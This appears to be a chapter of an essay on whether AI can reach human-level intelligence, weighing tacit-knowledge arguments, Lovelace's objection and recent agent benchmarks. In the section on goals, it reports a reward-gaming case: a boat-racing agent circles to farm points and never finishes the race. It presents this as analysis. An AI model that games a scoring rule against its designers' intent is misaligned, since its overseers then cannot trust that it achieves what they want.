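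These were good objections to the programs of 1972, but his predictions about particular tasks have held up less well. He thought further progress in speech recognition was unlikely, but phones can now transcribe almost anyone's speech. He also thought the outlook was poor for skills such as table tennis, in which a robot has to finish its calculations before the ball arrives. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player.

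### Turing on the missing rules

Turing had considered a similar argument in 1950, which he called "the argument from informality of behaviour". Nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every possible situation. Drivers may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights come on together. According to the argument, people would be no better than machines if they lived by a complete set of such rules, but no such set exists, so people are not machines.

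As Turing pointed out, the lack of a complete set of rules for how people act does not show that they aren't machines. He separated *rules of conduct*, which a person can know about and follow, from *laws of behaviour*, which are laws of nature applied to the body, such as "if you pinch a man, he will squeak". A machine has to obey laws of behaviour, but it doesn't need rules of conduct.

Failing to find laws of behaviour does not prove that there are none. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

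Dreyfus accepted that the brain is a physical object that processes energy, but he denied that this gives a programmer any rules for handling meaning. Turing's answer does not solve that practical problem, since it shows only that a person might be a machine, not that anyone could write the program.

### Denning's representation problem

Peter Denning, a computer scientist known for his work on how computers manage memory, has updated the argument for the age of language models. Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, traces what he sees as the failings of AI to Turing's belief that intelligence can exist without a body. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning cannot capture:

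- common sense
- people's daily dealings with each other and their surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A computer can work only with data and instructions in a physical form that it can recognise.
2. Tacit knowledge resists being put into such a form. People can't explain it, and they don't know what to measure in the body to reveal it.
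3. So tacit knowledge cannot get into a computer. Denning calls this the representation problem.
4. Human-level intelligence needs tacit knowledge, because even ordinary words get their meaning from it.
5. So computers will not reach human level, however large their neural networks become.

His main evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write common sense down. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, and Denning says these were still not enough to turn expert systems (programs built from the stated rules of human specialists) into real experts. He and Ted Lewis made a similar complaint in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), adding that specialists often couldn't explain what they knew. They did mention one success, a system called XCON, which worked out the right configuration for customers' computer orders and reportedly saved its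 owner 25 million dollars a year.

Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write down common sense, or at least not within 40 years. Pedwell (2024), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Common Sense Learning*, observes that such a system leaves out anything people cannot turn into precise machine-readable codes. But other programs have since done well on tests of common sense without anyone writing it down for them. One test asks what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." In a 2016 contest with questions of this type, the best program got 58% right. By about 2019, language models were getting around 90% right on the standard set. They may have seen some of the questions before, but nobody had given them rules for answering them.

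### Skills that nobody wrote down

Step 2 of Denning's argument treats two claims as one. The first, that people can't put tacit knowledge into words, is true by definition. The second is that no physical form could hold it in a way that a computer could use. The second doesn't follow from the first, as Kurt Fenstermacher argued in a 2005 paper whose abstract appears in *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*. A violinist can't describe her skill, but it exists physically in her brain and muscles. Similarly, a network that recognises cats holds that skill in its adjustable numbers, and nobody had to describe a cat to put it there.

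The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described this change in a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM. AI began with tasks that people could explain, such as chess and formal reasoning, and only later managed seeing and hearing, which babies master first. The later successes came once the internet had supplied enough labelled pictures, voices and text for machines to find patterns that people couldn't state.

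Dreyfus's own account of how people acquire skills fits this reply surprisingly well. He imagined someone waving a hand at random until it touches something and satisfies a need. She can then repeat the movement by following the principle "Do that again," without using physics or geometry. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, through trials and rewards, so a computer can do what Dreyfus thought of as an alternative to computation.

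Denning also expects neural networks to develop "machine tacit knowledge" that people cannot understand, a concession that weakens his case. If a network can hold know-how that nobody can state, then the fact that people cannot state their own know-how does not show that a machine cannot have it. He could still say that human tacit knowledge is different, but he would need a separate argument for that.

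However, a system can learn the wrong skill without anyone noticing. Fjelland describes a network that told huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy, but its makers found that it was relying on the snow in most of the wolf pictures. Kambhampati mentions that surgical ink marks beside harmless moles could mislead a commercially approved program for detecting skin cancer. He calls the neglect of explicit knowledge "Polanyi's revenge". He argues that developers now try to make machines learn everything from examples, and discard rules that people could simply have told the machines. He objects to this as wasteful and unsafe engineering, but leaves open whether learning alone might eventually be enough.

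### Are computers in the world?

Fjelland grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows that computers can handle tacit knowledge. Expert Go players often judge a position by intuition and can say only that it has "good shape", yet AlphaGo learned to judge positions too. He thinks this works only in an idealised world like that of the game, and not in everyday life, which computers have no part in because they don't grow up, belong to a culture or act.

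Fjelland draws two conclusions from this. The first is that computers can't understand causes. To find out whether one thing causes another, it helps to change the first and see what happens to the second. He argues that a computer can't do this, so it can only look for correlations. That is true of a program that only analyses a fixed set of records, but not of a robot that pushes a cup to see whether it slides, or of a program that changes a line of code and reruns the software to see whether the fault has gone.

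The second is that computers can't understand people. Fjelland uses a story by Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist who tries his best, but whose patients all get worse. Their decline makes no sense until we learn that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Fjelland is right that context matters more here than brain chemistry. But his readers get that context from a sentence, without having been in a camp. He accepts that they understand only partly, and that they can do so because they too live in the world. The dispute is over whether a machine that has only read about the world could understand as much, and the story can't settle that.

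Fjelland also tested the chatbot Mitsuku by asking whose hand he would be holding if the two of them shook hands. It answered correctly and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why. His criticism of that program was fair, but chatbots now explain such things easily, so the failure came from the methods of the time and not from its being a computer.

### Bodily skill and social skill

A sceptic can reply that machines learn only from the traces that skill leaves behind. A video of a violinist records the sound and the movement of her arm, but not the pressure of her fingers or the strain in her shoulder. Text records even less. (Denning adds that a robot could not know how the music feels to her, but that concerns experience, not performance.)

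The reply is right that much of the information is missing, but a violin pupil can't feel her teacher's muscles either. She watches, listens to comments, and practises until her playing sounds right. Traces can therefore be enough for a learner who can practise, which in the case of the violin includes a robot but not a system that has only text.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that the body is the lesser problem. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates three things that Polanyi's term had covered:

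| Kind of tacit knowledge | Why people don't put it into words | Example from cycling |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | They could, but nobody has taken the trouble | Which gear a friend's old bicycle tends to slip out of |
| Somatic (bodily) | Their bodies can do it, but they can't say how | Keeping one's balance |
| Collective (social) | It belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there | Knowing when a driver means to let you go first |

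Balance is an engineering problem. Engineers can give a machine sensors and motors, and it doesn't need to balance the way people do. Social knowledge is harder for a machine to acquire, because it changes as society changes and often includes knowing when to break a rule.

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) doesn't think that current language models acquire this knowledge as people do. A child spends her first years among a few people she trusts, who call the same things by the same names every day. Collins speculates that this is how she learns what truth is. A language model starts with the internet, where every opinion is available and nothing is stable. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong date and a mistake in its title, one didn't seem to exist, and two had titles adapted from other people's books.

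But Collins also thinks more can be learned from text than Dreyfus thought. He holds that "language contains practice", so that someone who spends long enough talking with members of a trade can converse like one of them without ever doing the work. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* argues that a language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have, but that an individual can learn it without such a body. Collins suggests that language models might one day get the equivalent of a child's early upbringing, if they become good enough at understanding speech and recognising objects. His argument is therefore about how current models learn, and it does not support the claim that machines can never acquire this know-how.

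Recent tests of language models support the same conclusion. *Large language models and scientific discourse*, a 2026 article in *Synthese*, reports that a panel of people and a panel of models gave very different answers to a new variant of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show. When a puzzle is very famous, the models may miss a small change that makes the usual answer nonsense. The article nevertheless predicts that models will soon match people on the new version as discussion of it spreads. The models would then be learning the answer from other people's discussion, as most people do.

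### Robots and physical common sense

Driving needs both bodily and social skill. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that Dreyfus and Collins both thought computers would never drive. Dreyfus argued that drivers can't turn their skill into explicit instructions, and Collins argued that driving in traffic requires social knowledge. By January 2025, Waymo's taxis had driven 56.7 million miles in American cities without a human driver. The company's own researchers estimated that the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

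Driverless cars still fail in ways that an ordinary driver wouldn't. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of them stopped and blocked traffic, partly because they were waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. The same month, Waymo recalled its software after its cars in Austin repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The rule about school buses is in the drivers' handbook, so that failure had little to do with tacit knowledge.

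Surgery is another skill that people learn mainly by watching and practising. In 2025 Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University trained a robot on recordings of people operating its instruments. Without human help, the robot then completed the 17-step clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which were in its training data, although it was slower than a surgeon. The organs came from dead animals, so the test involved no breathing or real bleeding.

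Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, is a more direct test of the claim about traces. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, which shows what happens to objects but not what anyone's muscles did, and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In two laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. People supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, and the team had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked. So video carries a good deal of usable physical knowledge, but V-JEPA 2 is far from matching a child's ability to tidy a room.

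Robots do worse as tasks get longer or as conditions differ from those in training (distribution shift). The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household jobs in a realistic simulation, and the winning entry scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished jobs. In another simulated test, Senyu Fei and colleagues made modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position, and the success rate of systems that had succeeded about 95% of the time fell below 30%. A person who can put a bowl on a shelf can also do it after taking a step to the left, so those systems had learned something much narrower than the human skill.

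More varied training seems to help. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot in about a hundred homes and then had it clean kitchens and bedrooms in new ones. In the company's tests, it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test rooms. The robot still made mistakes, and cleaning is only a small part of what people do with their hands.

Machines that only watch also have trouble with basic physics. In 2025, Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta made pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People told the possible videos from the impossible ones almost perfectly, but most of the models tested did no better than guessing in complicated scenes. Infants react to some events of this kind within their first year. Newer models may do better, but in 2025 this was a gap in the common sense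 that Denning puts first on his list.

### Does the argument cover machines with bodies?

Dreyfus assumed that people could in principle build an artificial agent with a body, if they used parts enough like those of a human being. He argued against digital computers running hand-written rules, including computers that control a robot. Today's robots do run on digital computers, but training sets most of the numbers that guide them, so his main objection doesn't apply to them. Fjelland's claim is also limited, because he says that computers will not have human-like intelligence *as long as* they don't grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. That leaves open what would happen if they did.

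Denning goes further and stresses that a robot has no *biological* body. His example is that a robot can't know how a musician feels, but to show a limit on what robots can do, he would have to name a task that needs living tissue and explain why sensors, motors and practice could not replace that tissue. Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, also sees a boundary between living and mechanical things, but he regards the success of neural networks as strong support for Polanyi and thinks they also model how bodies acquire habits.

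The argument is stronger against machines that learn only from text. They can't practise physical skills, and a written description of riding a bicycle leaves out most of what a rider has learned. But human-level machine intelligence, as defined here, concerns cognitive tasks, and a person who can't ride a bicycle may still be an excellent accountant. The sceptic therefore has to show that thinking depends on having a body. Dreyfus believed this because he thought abstract reasoning grows out of bodily skill.

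Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and had never been able to use her hands, yet she had learned a great deal from books that other people read to her and spoke with unusual intelligence. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that other people could move about in the world. He was right that she was not a disembodied mind, but her case suggests that a person can acquire a lot of common sense through language with very little physical practice. Sceptics therefore have to explain how much bodily experience is needed, and for which cognitive tasks.

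## Can a machine do only what people tell it to do?

Even a robot with years of practice would be a machine that people had designed and programmed, so it may seem that it could never do more than they had told it to do. Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of this idea in 1843. It underlies premise H2, the claim that a machine cannot get more out of its programs, data and instructions than people put in.

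### What Lovelace wrote

Lovelace had translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added long notes of her own. She began the last note by warning that people tend to overrate a new invention, then undervalue it once they notice their mistake. To guard against overrating the engine, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She thought it could carry out mathematical analysis but not anticipate any mathematical truth, and that its job was to help people use what they already knew.

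She did not mean that people had to know the answers. Most of the same note is a program for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many parts of mathematics. Each one follows from the earlier ones through the equation

$$0 = -\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2n-1}{2n+1} + B_1\frac{2n}{2} + B_3\frac{2n(2n-1)(2n-2)}{2\cdot 3\cdot 4} + \dots + B_{2n-1}$$

With $n = 1$ this gives $B_1 = 1/6$. With $n = 2$ it becomes $-3/10 + 2/6 + B_3 = 0$, so $B_3 = -1/30$. Lovelace calculated that 25 operation cards, the punched cards that set the engine's arithmetic, would be enough to compute every number in the sequence. Whoever punched the cards would know the procedure but not the numbers. In another note she suggested that the engine could clear up errors in astronomy. Astronomers had published about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the Moon's motion, and they disagreed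 even about the sign of 14 of them.

Lovelace thought people had to supply the procedure, and the machine could then produce results nobody knew. She was also describing one design, not every machine people might build.

In his *American Scholar* essay *No Ghost in the Machine*, Halpern nevertheless treats her remark as the last word on what computers can be. He reads it as two claims: a computer can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, and it can do *all* of that. The second claim explains why computers keep doing impressive things without, in his view, ever thinking. He is probably right that she meant to state a limit. But the limit is what "we know how to order", which grows whenever people discover a new kind of order to give, such as an order to learn from experience.

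### Is surprise the same as originality?

Douglas Hartree, a British mathematician and physicist who worked with early computers, qualified Lovelace's remark in 1949. Turing quotes him as saying that it does not rule out equipment that could "think for itself" or have something like a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. The machines of her time did not seem to have that property.

Turing agreed, and added that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed a suitable program could make it mimic any other digital computer. If any digital computer can learn, then Babbage's engine could have learned too, although this probably never occurred to Babbage or Lovelace.

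He replied to the objection itself that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what to expect. He foresaw that critics would credit the surprise to his own mind and not to the machine, and answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a mental act. He also thought the objection rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who knows a fact at once knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, merely working out consequences would be pointless.

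*Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, by Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, objects that Turing answered Lovelace by discussing surprise, when she had written about originating something. An event can be surprising without being original. Delacroix calls a move that AlphaGo played in 2016, which no Go expert had expected, "generative" but not original, because AlphaGo needed only what she calls operational autonomy, the kind a pupil has after mastering long division. Originality requires creative autonomy, the ability to question and change shared rules while remaining intelligible to the people who share them. Her longer version, *Can computers surprise us?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021), concludes that the learning machines of the day arguably lacked that ability.

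She is right that surprise reflects the limits of the person who is surprised. A broken thermometer can surprise its owner, and so can a coin that lands heads ten times running. But most work does not require the creative autonomy she asks for. Neither AlphaGo nor Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, changed the rules of Go. Creative autonomy matters more in politics, art and some areas of law, so a machine without it might fall short of human level at some tasks. Her argument was about the machines of 2021, though, and she gives no reason why later ones could not acquire it.

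Turing's point about consequences holds despite the criticism, and it bears directly on H2. A machine that draws consequences faster or further than people can will produce results that nobody knew, even if they all follow from what people gave it.

### Teaching a machine instead of programming it

Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines were part of Turing's answer to Lovelace, not to the argument from mathematical logic. They answer her objection better than Turing's point that machines often surprised him.

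Turing guessed that a program good enough for his imitation game would need no more than about $10^9$ binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would have needed some fifty years, if they threw nothing away. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would try out one child machine after another and keep the ones that learned well. This resembles evolution but should be faster, because an experimenter who sees a weakness can often think of a remedy instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

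Part of the teaching would consist of rewards and punishments, much as in today's reinforcement learning. Turing had taught a simple machine a few things this way, but he did not consider the experiment a real success. He also saw that such signals convey very little information. A thousand rewards or punishments carry at most a thousand bits, about as much as one sentence. The teacher therefore also needs another channel, such as a language for giving the machine orders.

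Turing argued that a machine can learn by changing lesser, temporary rules while its basic rules of operation stay fixed. This was his answer to the question of how a machine can change its rules if they determine everything it does. He compared the basic rules to the Constitution of the United States, which stays in place while the laws made under it change. He expected that a machine's teacher would often know little about what was happening inside it, so he found it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

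### Wiener against Samuel

Ten years later *Science* published a dispute about a machine that really had learned. It played checkers (draughts), and its author was Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach with a formula of the form

$$\text{score} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

Each $f$ measures some feature of the position, such as how many pieces the program is ahead or how freely its pieces can move, and each $w$ is that feature's weight. While it played, the program compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. The weight for being ahead in pieces stayed fixed so that the program would keep playing to win.

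*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that had only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. Nobody told it how much each feature mattered, or even whether the feature was good or bad. After 8 to 10 hours of play, it was better at checkers than Samuel, who wrote it. Samuel was no champion, though, and *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, published several years later, reports that a much improved version still could not beat the masters.

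In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) used programs like this one to attack the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which makes them both useful and dangerous. He conceded that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but perhaps years too late, as a driver may grasp what is happening only after the car has hit the wall. People who had played against the checkers programs reported original tactics, though the programs were clumsy at the end of a game because they used the same strategy there as in the middle.

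Samuel disagreed in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives his main argument. A machine has no will, he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

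Samuel's claim is surprising, since his own program could beat him at checkers. Whether he was right depends on what "put in" means. If it includes everything that follows from the program, then Samuel put in the weights, because his procedure led to them. H2 is then true but sets no useful limit, since he also "put in" a better game of checkers than he could play. If it includes only what he knew or decided himself, then he did not put in the weights, and his program is a counterexample to H2.

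The choice he finally offers, between magic and mechanism, is also a weak objection. Materialists such as Landgrebe and Smith already think that people are physical systems, and Wiener's argument doesn't depend on magic.

Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, later argued that Wiener had once underestimated computers. He was commenting on an optimistic paper that Wiener wrote in 1952, when Wiener still believed that computers would always be severely limited. Samuel thought that Wiener's later fears had proved largely unjustified. But he also said that in 1952 Wiener had been right about which tasks would be difficult for computers and wrong to assume that the difficult ones were impossible. Storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought computers could not do, had become their main use.

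### A test for originality

In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, addressed the feeling that a computer that obeys simple commands can only imitate thought. He thought sceptics were wrong to focus on whether a computer could produce a masterpiece. Nobody knows how people produce masterpieces, so nobody can tell how hard it would be for a machine. Most people never produce one, so by the sceptics' reasoning they cannot think either. Minsky wanted to explain ordinary common sense before arguing about genius.

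In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a test that a machine could pass or fail. A machine passes their Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output is not a fluke caused by faulty hardware, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
3. The machine's designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its structure, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

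Bringsjord and Ferrucci had written a program called BRUTUS that composed short stories about betrayal. The stories could pass for creative work, but the program failed the test because its programmers could explain exactly where everything in the stories came from.

It is hard to decide what counts as an explanation. If tracing every step of arithmetic is enough, no ordinary computer can pass, whatever it writes, because a patient designer can trace them all. A person would also fail if scientists could trace every event in her brain, yet nobody would think her novels less original as a result. If an explanation has to be one that a person can follow, a modern neural network passes too easily, since its makers usually cannot give such an explanation even when it writes nonsense. Under either definition, the result depends on what the designer knows rather than on how good the story is.

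Mark Riedl's replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 test, proposed in 2014, avoids this problem. A judge asks for a particular kind of work and sets conditions in plain language, such as a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the judge is satisfied, and a referee makes sure that the request is reasonable for an average person. Judges can make their requests harder and compare how far different machines get. Because the test measures performance, it is closer to the question of human-level ability, though it no longer has much to do with Lovelace's worry.

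### Telling a machine the steps, the learning rule or the goal

The word "told" is as ambiguous as "put in". A person may tell a machine every step to take, only how to learn, or only what to achieve. The table compares four cases. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to work through a task.

| Case | Who supplied the steps? | Who supplied the learning rule? | Who supplied the goal? |
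|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program for noughts and crosses | The programmer | Nobody; it does not learn | The programmer |
| Samuel's checkers program | Samuel in part, but the program found most of the weights | Samuel | Samuel |
| Current AI agent | Mostly training | Its developers | Its developers and users |
| Child | Teachers in part, but mostly her own practice | Evolution | Her own needs and wishes, and other people |

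If "told" means that someone specified every step, the objection is true of the noughts-and-crosses program and false of systems that learn. Halpern would disagree, because every computer still carries out elementary operations on ones and zeros exactly as ordered. He writes that if we slowed a computer down enough to follow it, we might think it the stupidest device ever invented, though he himself considers it neither stupid nor intelligent. A single brain cell seen in slow motion would not look clever either. Halpern is right about the operations, but nobody who wrote an instruction to multiply two numbers was telling the machine which checkers move to make or how to repair a piece of software.

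People do write the procedures by which machines learn, so in this sense the objection is largely true. But it would support H2 only if a machine could never become better at something than the people who wrote its learning procedure, and Samuel's program became better at checkers than he was. The program was limited in a different way, because it could use only the features on his list. Modern networks learn their own features from photographs or text, so they don't have that limit.

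Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article, stated the objection more carefully. A computer's conclusions, he wrote, are the logical consequences of the data and the program that people feed into it. Mathematicians can make this exact. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, which is one way to measure how much information $x$ contains. If a program of length $|p|$ prints $x$ when it runs on data of length $|d|$, then

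$$K(x) \le |p| + |d| + \text{a small overhead}$$

So in one sense H2 is a theorem, because a computer without a source of randomness cannot output more information than its program and data contain. But great skill may need very little information. The rules of checkers fit on a page, and they determine whether perfect play leads to a draw or a win for one side. Although the rules had always determined the answer, people played for centuries without knowing it. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw, using computations that had begun in 1989.

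Machines can also write some of the learning rules themselves. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a computer search had found a rule for reinforcement learning that beat hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. A sceptic can reply that people wrote the search procedure, and can always trace a machine's behaviour back to some rule that people wrote. But the further back the sceptic has to go to find that rule, the less it determines what the machine will eventually do.

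The objection is strongest when "told" means that people chose the machine's goal. Samuel gave his program its sense of direction. Oliver Selfridge, another pioneer of machine learning, wanted programs to develop useful actions that their makers had neither programmed nor foreseen. But these programs were to maximise a quantity he called "hedony", according to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a historical article about his work.

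Getting its goals from people doesn't prevent a machine from performing very well, since most employees also get their goals from someone else. The people who set a goal don't need to know how to reach it either, as reinforcement learning shows. Minsky pointed out in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* that blind trial and error may take far too long, so in practice a program also needs some way to tell whether it is making progress.

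A machine that is told only its goal may also do something that nobody wanted. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles he cannot sell. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered its boat in circles to hit them. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but on average the program scored about 20% more than human players. It did what the scoring rule rewarded, which was not what the people who wrote the rule intended.

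The sceptic can still point to work in which choosing the goal is most of the job, or in which nobody can write a reliable test for success. A scientist has to decide which question is worth two years of work, and an editor has to recognise a good book that is unlike anything the publisher has put out. Human-level performance would have to include many of these cognitive tasks.

### People are taught too

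People also get their abilities from teaching and biology. Turing wondered whether anyone can be sure that their original work did not grow from an idea a teacher gave them, or come from following well-known general principles. Creative Computing (1977), a magazine for computer hobbyists, quoted a well-known AI researcher who thought it obviously true that computers can do only what people program them to do, but added that this "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it". In his view, people also think and create by means of a program, which biology gave them and which changes as they deal with the world.

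This is a good answer to H2 as a general principle. If nothing could exceed what went into it, no pupil could outdo her teachers, and no one could have been the first to prove a theorem. Anyone who still wants to apply the principle to machines has to explain why it applies only to them.

The parallel fails in some respects. Nobody designed people for a purpose, whereas developers choose a machine's training with particular uses in mind. This matters for whose intentions a machine carries out, which was Samuel's concern, but has little bearing on how well the machine can perform. A more important difference is that a child is born with needs of her own. She gets hungry or bored, goes looking for things and decides what to practise. An AI agent normally starts when somebody gives it a task and stops when the task is over.

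Engineers can imitate some of a child's curiosity. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained a program to play Super Mario Bros by rewarding it only for reaching situations that it could not yet predict. It got through about 30% of the first level without any reward from the game. People chose the rule for rewarding it, just as evolution gave children their curiosity, but curiosity does far more for a child than this rule did for the program.

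Children also become less dependent as they grow up. By the age of thirty, most people can go months without instructions from a parent or teacher, and they can reject much of what they learned. The Ada Lovelace Institute's article emphasizes this ability to change the values people were raised with. The reply from genes and teaching shows that dependence at the start does not have to last. Whether machines are becoming less dependent is a separate question that researchers can answer by measurement.

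### How much direction do current systems need?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can finish without help. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long skilled people take over each. It then lets the agents try them and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is called the 50% time horizon. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates.

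| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures predate a correction in March 2026, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long. Even so, the rise from minutes to many hours in three years is far larger than these errors.

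If $\beta$ is 1, which is close to what METR's early results implied, an agent with a 12-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person 3 hours, and a 99% chance on tasks that take about 7 minutes. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that people can safely leave the agent alone for 12 hours. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and mostly with automatic scoring. The results are strong evidence that agents no longer need people to tell them the steps of many long tasks, but almost no evidence about choosing goals, since METR chose all the goals.

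Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company has a commercial interest in a high number. An outside team that applied the same scale to the same records might well get a different percentage. The rise since February is harder to explain by generous ratings, unless they became much more generous over that period.

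OpenAI's figures from the same month are less impressive. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours had needed human intervention. That share excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at, say, 70% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 35% without help. The results probably differ from METR's long horizons because a company's real research has vaguer instructions than test problems and no automatic scoring.

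These figures refute the claim that machines depend *entirely* on people's instructions. Dependence comes in degrees, and in software at least it has fallen quickly, but it could still level off well above zero. An agent that needs one correction a day is very useful, but it can't replace the person who knows when to correct it. The trend also doesn't show that the last few corrections will be as easy to remove as the first thousand.

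*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) examines that remainder most directly. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who knew the problems best, rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on work that competes with their own. The agents also did not have to find the questions, which is one of the hardest parts of research.

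## Can a machine that learned from people go beyond them?

People give a machine more than instructions. A language model also learns from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, and then from people's ratings of its answers. So someone who accepts that AI agents need fewer instructions each year can still argue that everything these agents know came from us, and that they can only reproduce it. This argument uses premise H2 again, applying it to data.

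### Models as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, while a language model condenses what people have written and can also rearrange it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters the model has summarised.

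Passing information on is different from discovering it. People and other animals act on a changing world, build new models of it and revise them when they turn out wrong. Farrell and colleagues think large AI models lack this ability and won't gain it by being made bigger. They expect these systems to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in new ones. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 restatement of the argument, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

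Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik tested the idea by asking children, adults and language models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. Most people associate a ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults mostly chose the teapot, and the models of the time did worse.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier went further in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "There Is No A.I." He thinks these systems are more accurately described as a form of collaboration between the people whose work went into them, and he wants developers to trace and pay the contributors who matter most to a given answer.

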